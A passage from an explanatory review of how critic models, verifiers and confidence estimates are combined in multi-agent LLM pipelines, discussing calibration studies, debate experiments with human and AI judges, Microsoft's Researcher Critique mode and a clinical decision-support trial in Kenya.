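| Qwen, trained on critiques | 0.179 / 0.644 | 0.588 / 0.593 | 0.571 / 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | 0.261 / 0.559 | 0.480 / 0.274 | – |
| DeepSeek, self-critique prompt | 0.278 / 0.541 | 0.516 / 0.271 | – |
| DeepSeek, trained on 20% and 80% | 0.235 / 0.597 | 0.467 / 0.301 | 0.476 / 0.276 |
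| DeepSeek, trained on critiques | 0.176 / 0.630 | 0.432 / 0.328 | 0.434 / 0.350 |

Training on critiques gave the lowest ECE in every column for both models, though it made almost no difference on a third set of questions, which asked for single facts. The split between question types remained after training. On StrategyQA, critiques of uncertainty did worse than critiques of confidence, with an ECE of 0.221 for Qwen and 0.223 for DeepSeek. On the open-ended mathematics problems, critiques of uncertainty did better, with an ECE of 0.558 for Qwen and 0.405 for DeepSeek.

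Much of the improvement in ECE may come from better answers. On StrategyQA, training on critiques raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered its ECE by 4.7. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 8.3 points and its ECE fell by 8.5. If an overconfident model keeps stating the same confidence and gets more questions right, its ECE falls by as much as its accuracy rises. Higher accuracy alone can't explain the gains in AUROC, but those gains could be partly chance. Judging from Qwen's scores, each of these two test sets has only about 230 questions.

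DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.274 on mathematics before training means that it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It was right 65% of the time, so stating 100% confidence on every answer would have given an ECE of 0.35, better than its actual 0.480. The model must have given some right answers very low confidence, or the program misread its numbers. Training raised AUROC to 0.328, which Zong and colleagues count as an improvement, but reversing the confidence ranking would have given 0.73 before training and 0.67 after.

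They also report that the student surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, based on GPT-4o's ECE of 0.526 on MATH-Perturb. But the untrained student's ECE was already lower than that, and GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.683 was far higher than the student's. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o remained better calibrated than either student, with an ECE of 0.103.

The transfer results are the best argument for written critiques over suggested numbers. Training on suggested numbers from StrategyQA did not improve Qwen's calibration on mathematics, but training on critiques lowered its ECE from 0.609 to 0.571. Its accuracy on those problems also rose, from 37.8% to 42.2%, so the critiques may have improved its reasoning more than its judgement of its own answers. GPT-4o's critiques explain where the student's solution departs from the reference, and a student could learn from that explanation without getting better at estimating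 its confidence.

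## How the aggregator combines votes, critic verdicts and confidence

After the solvers and critics finish, a pipeline may have several conflicting answers, verdicts and confidence estimates. The aggregator combines them into one answer, often with a single confidence estimate. It can count votes, apply a weighted or probabilistic rule, or pass everything to another model.

When the aggregator counts votes, the critic can affect the result only indirectly. Its verdict can remove an answer before the vote, and its objections can persuade a solver to vote differently, but each remaining vote counts the same.

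A weighted rule lets a verdict raise or lower an answer's score by an amount that depends on how reliable the critic is. Designers usually estimate that reliability from questions with known answers.

A model that reads everything can use the critic's reasons as well as its verdict, act on an objection that every solver ignored, or write an answer that nobody proposed. However, its own ability may limit the result. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested a debate between GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 in which GPT-4o mini summarised the discussion and chose the answer. On BIGGSM, a set of hard calculation problems, Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% and GPT-4o mini alone scored 62.8%. Together they scored 63.0%, so the summariser apparently made little use of the stronger model, though the discussion format may also have contributed to the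 low score.

### Updating the odds after a verdict

In the running example, an acceptance from the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3, from 1.5 (a probability of 60%) to 4.5 (82%). This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and lowers the probability from 60% to 18%.

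If the solver's confidence is calibrated, the aggregator can start from that confidence instead of the average accuracy. An answer with 80% confidence has odds of 4 to 1 of being correct, and the verifier's acceptance triples them to 12 to 1, or 92%. This assumes that the verifier is as reliable on confident answers as on doubtful ones, and that it did not base its verdict on the solver's confidence.

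When a critic returns a probability that already includes the solver's accuracy, the aggregator should use that probability as it stands. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the critic combines that with its own check to report 82%. Multiplying the solver's odds of 1.5 by the critic's odds of 4.5 would raise the estimate to 87% by counting the solver's accuracy twice.

### False certainty from agreement

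If a second verifier with the same error rates also accepts the answer, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's, the odds rise to 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5, or 93%. If the second verifier only repeats the first verdict, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 82%. The aggregator receives two acceptances in both cases. With five acceptances, the probability is 99.7% if the verifiers' errors are independent, but still 82% if all five are copies of one verdict.

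Real verifiers usually fall between these extremes because models share some mistakes. In the earlier example where the verifier shared a quarter of the solver's errors, the second acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.3, which gave a probability of 85%.

With two verifiers, a designer can avoid assuming the verifiers are independent by counting how often answers are right when both accept, when both reject, and when they disagree. But ten verifiers have 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts, and few developers have enough labelled questions to estimate a probability for each.

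### A tally that includes the revised answer

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, describe a weighted tally for questions about images. The solver is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they trained to improve its confidence. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, serves as the expert. The system builds up a score for each candidate answer from four sources:

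1. The solver answers eight times. Each answer's initial score is the sum of the confidences behind it, which the system then normalises. The confidence comes from token probabilities.
2. The expert sees the list of candidate answers and divides a probability of 1 among them. The system adds half of each probability to that answer's score.
3. The expert criticises the solver's answer, and the solver answers again. The new answer gets 0.5.
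4. The solver answers once more by a method that contrasts the original image with a noisy copy. That answer also gets 0.5.

The answer with the highest total wins. The expert can change the order of the steps, but this does not change their weights.

The same arithmetic applies to the soda problem. Suppose five of eight equally confident samples give 11 and three give 14. If the initial scores sum to 1, they are 0.625 for 11 and 0.375 for 14. The expert assigns 40% to 11 and 60% to 14, which raises the scores to 0.825 and 0.675. If the criticism persuades the solver to answer 14, that answer takes the lead with 1.175. A vote for 11 in the last check would then raise its score to 1.325 and put it back in the lead.

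This tally gives no weight to the critic's objection itself. If the solver ignores a correct objection and repeats the wrong answer, 11, the system adds 0.5 to that answer's score and makes it more likely to win. An aggregator that subtracted points for an objection would avoid this, but it would also penalise right answers that the critic wrongly objected to.

Du and colleagues removed one step at a time to measure each step's contribution. The table lists percentage accuracy on two sets of visual mathematics problems (MathVista and Math-Vision) and two broader sets (MMStar and MMMU), and the reported time in seconds.

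| Version | MathVista | Math-Vision | MMStar | MMMU | Average | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.5 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 11.03 |
| No criticism and revision | 74.6 | 37.9 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 8.55 |
| No noisy-image check | 74.2 | 39.1 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 8.85 |
| No sampled vote | 70.5 | 35.0 | 67.4 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 4.66 |
| Majority vote alone | 69.8 | 30.1 | 69.0 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 5.76 |

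Criticism and revision added 3.1 points on average and took about 2.5 extra seconds. The noisy-image check, which uses no critic, added 2.5 points in about the same time, so some of the critic step's benefit may come from having another answer in the tally. The experiment did not test this by having the solver answer again without criticism and giving that answer the same 0.5 in the tally.

The expert's own ability also matters. The system averaged 64.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expert and 57.2% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the solver is based on. With the Qwen expert, the system's average beat the majority vote's by 1.8 points or only 0.6, depending on whether the vote scored 64.0% or 69.0% on MMStar. The paper reports both scores. Du and colleagues don't report how well Gemini answers the questions alone, so its criticism may have helped mainly by passing on its own solutions.

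### Combining the confidences of two agents

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) looked for a single confidence value for the outcome of a two-agent debate. Each agent answered alone, read the other's reasoning and answered again. They tested six pairs of open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five benchmarks: BoolQ, college-level questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, two datasets on the stance a text takes on a topic, and one on hate speech.

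Their main method first recalibrates each agent's confidence on labelled questions. An agent's second answer then replaces its first only if the debate raised its confidence by more than a learned threshold. Finally, the method combines the two remaining confidences, c₁ and c₂. If the agents agree:

combined confidence = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If they disagree, the more confident agent's answer wins. With c₁ as the larger confidence:

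combined confidence = c₁(1 − c₂) / (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁))

If two agents choose the same answer with 80% confidence each, the combined confidence in that answer is 94%. If one agent is 80% confident in an answer and the other is 60% confident in a different one, the combined confidence in the first answer is 73%.

These combined figures were too high. Elahi and colleagues corrected them by raising the combined odds to a power w, which they fitted on labelled questions. The median w was 0.65. Two agreeing confidences of 80% have combined odds of 16. Raising 16 to the power 0.65 gives about 6.1, which lowers the combined confidence from 94% to 86%. The correction cut average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with confidence from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence, without changing the system's answers.

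Elahi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to agents that partly repeat the same evidence, noting that w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. But their definition of w rules out values above 1, which would have pointed the other way. The formula for disagreement also assumes that one of the two answers is right, but on a four-option question both can be wrong. Even if the agents were independent and chose evenly among the wrong options, the 73% in the example should be about 65%. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, and the correction helped there too, so shared evidence is probably part of the explanation.

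The combined confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The main measure, AUARC, summarises the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system withholds more of its least confident ones. The method's median gain over a system that debated only when the agents disagreed was 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence.

One simpler method, recalibrating the better agent's confidence after an ordinary debate, was better calibrated than the combined figure. Its average ECE was 0.029 or 0.034, depending on the type of confidence, about half that of the combined figure even after the latter's correction. The combined figure had the better Brier score (0.206 against 0.221 with token probabilities) because it better separated right answers from wrong ones.

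The debate itself seems to have contributed little. Elahi and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the debate and combined the models' confidence in their first answers. The full method beat this version by a median of only 0.08 AUARC points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence, yet the paper's text describes the version without debate as substantially less effective. These figures may be wrong, because another row in the same table reports a negative median alongside gains in 17 of 30 pairs, which is impossible. If they are right, most of the benefit came from combining two models' first answers.

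### Confidence-weighted debate and recalibration

Agents can also show each other their confidence during the debate. Lin and Hooi tested this with GPT-4o mini and either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. After giving their first answers, the agents debated for two rounds. If they still disagreed, the system returned the more confident agent's answer.

This rule requires the two models to use the same confidence scale. Suppose one model reports 95% and is right 70% of the time, while the other reports 80% and is right 85% of the time. The rule picks the first model's answer whenever they disagree, although the second is more reliable. Platt scaling corrects a score s with a curve fitted to labelled questions:

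recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A·s + B)))

The constants A and B normally leave the order of one model's scores unchanged. But if the designer fits them separately for each model, they can change which model is more confident.

On MMLU with Phi-4, recalibrating token-probability confidence by Platt scaling raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. When only one of the two agents was right after the first debate round, that agent was the more confident one in only 27 of 99 cases with raw scores, compared with 100 of 174 with Platt scaling. On average over two model pairs and four benchmarks, Platt scaling raised accuracy by 1.6 points with token probabilities and 1.2 points with stated confidence.

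Recalibration sometimes lowered accuracy. On MATH with Llama, applying Platt scaling to token probabilities lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 71.1%. Applying histogram binning to stated confidence, which replaces each score with the share of correct answers among those with similar scores, lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point.

Showing agents each other's confidence helped mostly during the debate, before the system chose a final answer. With recalibrated token probabilities, the system scored 3.3 points higher on average than a debate without confidence. But it scored only about half a point higher than the average of its two agents after the debate, so choosing the more confident agent added little. Elahi and colleagues also tested this choice after ordinary debates, in which agents could not see each other's confidence. Choosing the more confident agent then scored within about a point of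 the better agent on every benchmark.

Agents can also learn calibration during training, as in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. That system takes a majority vote after the last round, so confidence affects the result only through the agents' revisions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the trained debate averaged 75.5% across six benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for a vote over five untrained answers and 70.3% for ordinary debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 70.9%, 68.5% and 66.7%, respectively.

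The trained agents have an advantage over the untrained vote that is unrelated to confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* includes a fairer comparison, in which both systems start from a more varied set of answers and one trains without the reward for calibrated confidence. The reward added 2.0 points on average with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama.

### Turning a critic's score into a probability

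A critic that returns 0.9 may be right about such answers 90% of the time or 60%. If developers have labelled questions, they can recalibrate its scores as they would a solver's. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for systems without labels. The method applies to agents that carry out tasks on websites, phones and command lines, where a critic estimates before each action whether that action will advance the task.

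After a task, a model reviews what happened and labels each action productive or unproductive by a majority of five votes. The system stores the action, its context, the feedback that followed, the label and the critic's original confidence. The critic's parameters stay fixed, but before judging a new action it reads the stored records of the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones. It can then see, for example, that it once gave 90% confidence to a similar click that was later labeled unproductive.

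In a test on recorded web tasks with GPT-5.4, the stored examples lowered the critic's ECE from 0.318 to 0.176 and its Brier score from 0.332 to 0.206, and raised its AUROC from 0.672 to 0.704. When the critic saw only productive examples, ECE was 0.241, so including failures contributed substantially to the improvement. Replacing the model's labels with true ones lowered ECE only slightly further, to 0.169.

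The resulting scores were still poor probabilities by Zeng and colleagues' strict test, which largely counts an action as right only if it matches a reference. In their results for the same recorded tasks, only 19.4% of actions passed. If that rate applies to the GPT-5.4 run, a critic that gave every action a 19.4% chance of passing would have a Brier score of 0.156, better than the method's 0.206, though it could not rank the actions. When a more lenient model judged the actions and also accepted sensible alternatives to the reference, the method's ECE fell to 0.076 and its AUROC rose to 0.835. A critic's calibration therefore depends on what the designer counts as right.

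The method needs feedback that arrives after the critic has given its score. A web page provides this feedback by changing after a click, but a question-answering system often gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. Zeng and colleagues did not test the method on such systems.

### Withholding an answer

A usable probability lets the aggregator decide when not to answer. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one costs L, and no answer counts as zero, the system should answer only if:

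confidence > L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 67%. In the running example, the system should give the accepted answers, which are right 82% of the time, and withhold the rejected ones, which are right 18% of the time. Over 100 questions, it gives 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for a net gain of 30. If it gave all 100 answers, it would have a net loss of 20.

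Double counting can push an answer over the threshold when it should stay below. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%. A single acceptance gives only 82%, but two acceptances treated as independent give 93%, so the system answers. If the second verifier only repeated the first, those answers are still right 82% of the time, and each does an average net harm of about 0.8 times the good a right answer does.

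The correction that Elahi and colleagues apply matters in the same way. It lowers the combined confidence in the earlier example from 94% to 86%, so a system with a 90% threshold would refuse instead of answering. But it barely changes the order of the confidences, so a system that always withholds its least confident 20% of answers would withhold nearly the same ones with or without the correction.

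Zeng and colleagues tested that second kind of rule on the recorded web tasks. Setting aside the lowest-confidence half of the actions raised the share of correct actions among the rest from 19.4% to 28.8%. When the critic reasoned about each action without stored examples, the share rose to 23.4%.

They also simulated an error-free reviewer who corrects the three least confident actions in each task. The share of tasks completed rose from 2.1% to 23.7% with the stored examples and to 22.8% with the agent's own stated confidence. It reached 34.9% when the reviewer always knew which actions were wrong.

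### Calling the critic only when it is likely to help

The aggregator can also use disagreement to decide whether to call a critic. Suppose two solvers agree on 60 of 100 questions and are right on 54 of them. On the other 40, the system's provisional answer is right 12 times. A critic that repairs 20% of wrong answers and harms 5% of right ones would repair 1.2 of the agreed answers and harm 2.7, a net loss of 1.5. On the disputed questions, it would repair 5.6 and harm 0.6. Criticising every answer would raise the total from 66 right answers to 69.5, while criticising only the disputed ones would raise it to 71 with 40% of the critic calls.

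Elahi and colleagues compared debate on every question with debate only after disagreement. The table gives the change in F1 points relative to the better single agent.

| Questions | Debate always | Debate on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −4.8 | −0.2 |
| Stance (VAST) | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Stance (EZStance) | −8.2 | −0.6 |
| Hate speech (HatEval) | −3.3 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | +3.1 |

The two systems treat disputed questions the same way, so nearly all of the difference must come from questions the agents initially agreed on. Debating those questions made the results worse on four of the five sets. On MMLU it helped slightly, so the agents must have corrected some answers that both had initially got wrong. A system that skips the critic whenever solvers agree cannot correct those shared mistakes.

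*MAgICoRe* (2024) uses a problem's estimated difficulty to decide whether to refine the solutions. The system samples several solutions, scores them with two reward models, and classifies the problem as easy or hard. For easy problems, it aggregates the existing solutions. For hard ones, a reviewer uses scores for each step to write targeted feedback, and another agent writes a new solution. The system then scores the new solutions and can start another round. This could catch a mistake that every solver makes, if the reward models give it a low score.

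An alternative that uses less compute is to show solvers a summary of each other's answers and allow one revision, as in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The system stops low-confidence solutions early to save tokens, then lists the leading answers with the number of solutions behind each and one sample of the reasoning. Solvers can revise each surviving solution once after reading this list, and the system aggregates the results. No model writes a critique, but if a solver is confidently wrong, the list can show it that most other attempts reached a different answer.

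Zhang and colleagues report 28 right answers with GPT-OSS on 30 competition problems from HMMT 2025, compared with 25 for a system that only stopped weak solutions early. The difference of three problems could easily be due to chance. The revision also makes the final vote a poor measure of confidence. If ten solutions give 14 and one gives 11, and that one switches to 14 after reading the list, the vote becomes unanimous without any new evidence for 14. A system that reports the share of votes as its confidence should therefore use the count from before the revision.

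## Effects on long reports, human decisions and real outcomes

Most of the experiments so far score a pipeline's final answer against an answer key. In use, someone reads the answer and decides what to do, and a better answer may not lead to a better decision or a better outcome. Suppose a critic corrects ten of 100 answers. If users act on six of the corrections, and the original answer would have caused lasting damage in only one of those six cases, the ten corrections prevent lasting damage in one case.

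### Research reports with a second model

Microsoft's Researcher is an agent that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report with citations. gauravanand describes Critique as its default mode. In this mode, one model plans the task, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. A second model checks the reliability of the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for each key claim, then writes an improved final version. Microsoft nevertheless says it does not want the reviewer to become a second author. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program*, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it.

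In Microsoft's Council, GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time. Council keeps both reports whole, and a judge model summarizes where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The user, rather than a model, then chooses a report or combines them. Agreement between the two reports may reassure users more than it should, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Microsoft's announcement and help page report no test of whether Council helps users reach better conclusions.

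Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten domains. Critique attempted each task five times, and GPT-5.2 graded the reports on factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. In the main result, Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than Perplexity Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. But the two products come from different companies and probably also differ in search tools and prompts, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of adding a reviewer.

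Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The gain for citations was also significant, but the post gives no figure. If DRACO's total is an average of the four scores, the single-model version was already ahead of Perplexity, and the reviewer accounts for less than half of Critique's 7-point lead.

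Critique did significantly better than the single-model version in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and searches for hard-to-find facts (p = 0.16). Each domain had only ten tasks on average, too few to rule out that the reviewer helped in these two as well.

The grading may favour Critique. Microsoft asks the reviewer to improve completeness and citations, which DRACO also scores, so some of the gain could come from matching the grader's rubric more closely. Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges give higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves, so a GPT grader might favour Microsoft's GPT drafts over Perplexity's Claude-based reports. Human graders could have tested both possibilities, but the post reports no human grades.

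The post also has no result for Claude working alone in Researcher, so readers can't rule out re-solving, which Ning and colleagues tested with their four conditions. It gives no figures for the cost or waiting time the second model adds.

### People and models as judges of a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI criticism helps a judge choose between two answers. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for different statements in each pair over three rounds, each seeing the other's earlier arguments. The judge chose a statement and rated confidence in that choice from 0 to 100, then read the debate and answered again.

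For comparison, some judges talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned statement whether or not it was true. The analysis included 507 people without expertise in the topics, each of whom saw only one debate or adviser. The researchers roughly balanced the numbers who started with true and false beliefs about the general topic. In one condition, the final question was about a related subtopic that the debate had not covered.

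| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |

Only the gain in the second row is statistically significant. In that condition, 19 of the 54 people who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after the debate (35%), and four of the 38 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one (11%). If the 23 switches had been unrelated to who was right, about nine or ten would have been away from a right answer. The debate therefore helped people tell the true statement from the false one. Still, their final score was 57.6%, and with only 92 people, the difference from the 50% expected from guessing could be due to chance.

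The adviser corrected 41% of wrong answers but made 44% of right ones wrong, so people followed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. It also raised their confidence more than the debate did. A user who reads one AI critique with no reply from the solver is in a similar position, although a normal critic isn't instructed to defend a false claim.

Some of the AI judges answered normally, and the others had a system prompt that gave them a true or false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the debate.

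| AI judge | No induced belief | True belief induced | False belief induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 → 62.8 | 81.0 → 70.0 | 25.2 → 32.5 |
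| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 → 58.6 | 81.5 → 74.1 | 44.7 → 13.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | 77.0 → 62.0 | 11.3 → 17.5 |

Without induced beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly and only Gemma got significantly worse. The order of the arguments accounts for much of Gemma's decline. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second.

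Starting accuracy explains much of the contrast in the paper's title. Without an induced belief, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from right to wrong on 17 of the 162 questions it had first answered correctly, the same rate as the human judges. It corrected five of its 28 wrong answers, or 18%, about half the human rate. Even if it had corrected errors at the human rate, its accuracy would have fallen from 85.3% to 81.5%, because it had few errors to correct. Every AI judge without an induced belief was also more accurate before reading the debate than the people were after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and these models probably knew most of the facts already.

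The results for false beliefs are harder to interpret. The prompt instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false answer may just have been playing its role.

### Confidence and group decisions

People became more confident after a debate, while many AI judges became less confident. Debate lowered the mean confidence of panels of three or seven AI judges with induced beliefs by 3.3 to 4.7 points in all seven set-ups. Results for single judges varied more. Claude's confidence fell in every debate condition. The other four proprietary models' confidence changed by less than a point when they had no induced belief, and fell by 1.2 to 8.4 points when they had one.

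The panel judges' confidence followed the induced belief more closely than the truth. For judges with a true belief, confidence after the debate separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89. For judges with a false belief, AUROC was 0.10 to 0.37, so they were usually less confident when they were right. Weighting such judges' votes by confidence would reinforce the beliefs they started with. Human confidence was more useful, as keeping only the answers with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0% in a pooled sample.

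The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

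Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to agree on an answer. The share of panels with a right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 out of 386. Carro and colleagues attribute this to conformity. But they marked about 16 panels wrong because those panels never reached agreement, which could account for most of the loss.

Discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude copies. The mixed panels combined several models and also gave each judge a demographic persona, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

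### An AI check on clinicians

OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), was an early critic that wrote for human reviewers. It pointed out bugs in code, and the reviewers decided which of its comments to keep. Reviewers using it found about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

In AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, GPT-4o is the critic and a clinical officer is the solver. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship, and they treat patients without a doctor. GPT-4o reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can keep the original decision.

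*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned access within each clinic. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, with 95% intervals, for clinicians who had the tool.

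| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and about one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%.

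Low uptake may partly explain the small initial effect on diagnosis and treatment. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The software also generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but did not display them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others. Penda was also adjusting the prompts during the first month, so the later improvement may not be due to higher uptake alone.

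Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before it responded. The share of their visits with a red first signal fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45–50%. An LLM solver with fixed parameters would not learn from criticism like this unless the pipeline stored the feedback.

Some of the measured improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care, because the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes and the physicians judged the visits from those notes. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

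Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with AI models, which agreed with the physicians somewhat better than the physicians agreed with each other. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. AI graders may therefore overstate the benefit of AI criticism, which is another reason to want human grades for Critique.

The study found no clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Some of the patient measures may reflect satisfaction more than health, since patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

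### What happened to patients in a randomised trial

A later trial measured patient outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed their patients for 14 days between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

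The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the two groups were distributed very differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group. The 95% interval for the adjusted effect runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures and says it was not statistically significant. That figure matches the adjusted odds, not the raw rates.

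An expert panel reviewed 2,000 records. The odds that the panel rated a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds for a treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific measures of care, such as correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The intervals are wide enough to allow for some benefit, but these results are another reason to suspect that the tool improved the written records more than the treatment.

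Clinicians still did not always follow the advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Four per cent of the messages were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following every alert would also have caused some errors.

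Treatment failure may also have been too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. A trial of that size could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, according to a rough calculation that ignores differences between clinicians.

### Cost and delay

The cost of each additional right answer is the critic's extra cost per question divided by the gain in accuracy. If a critic adds 10 cents per question and raises accuracy by two percentage points, each additional right answer costs $5. That could be worth paying for a medical decision but not for a trivia question.

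In the olympiad experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reviewer pipeline had a solve rate 6.4 points higher than the single-agent solver with the same number of submissions. It used about 5.5 million extra tokens for each additional problem solved. Microsoft's post includes no token counts, so the same calculation isn't possible for Critique.

Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of AI Consult's model at $0.04 per patient. If that also applies to the 2025 study, where the tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits, each one avoided cost about 72 cents in model use. Clinicians' time could cost far more. The median visit in that study took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference of about an hour over 18 visits, although the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so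 it is unclear whether the tool slows clinicians down.

Criticism can also be less useful when it arrives late. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to reverse them. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models so that clinicians would get feedback in time to use it, and reworked the software until responses took less than three seconds on average. In this setting, a critic that takes a minute to respond might prevent fewer errors than a faster but less accurate one.
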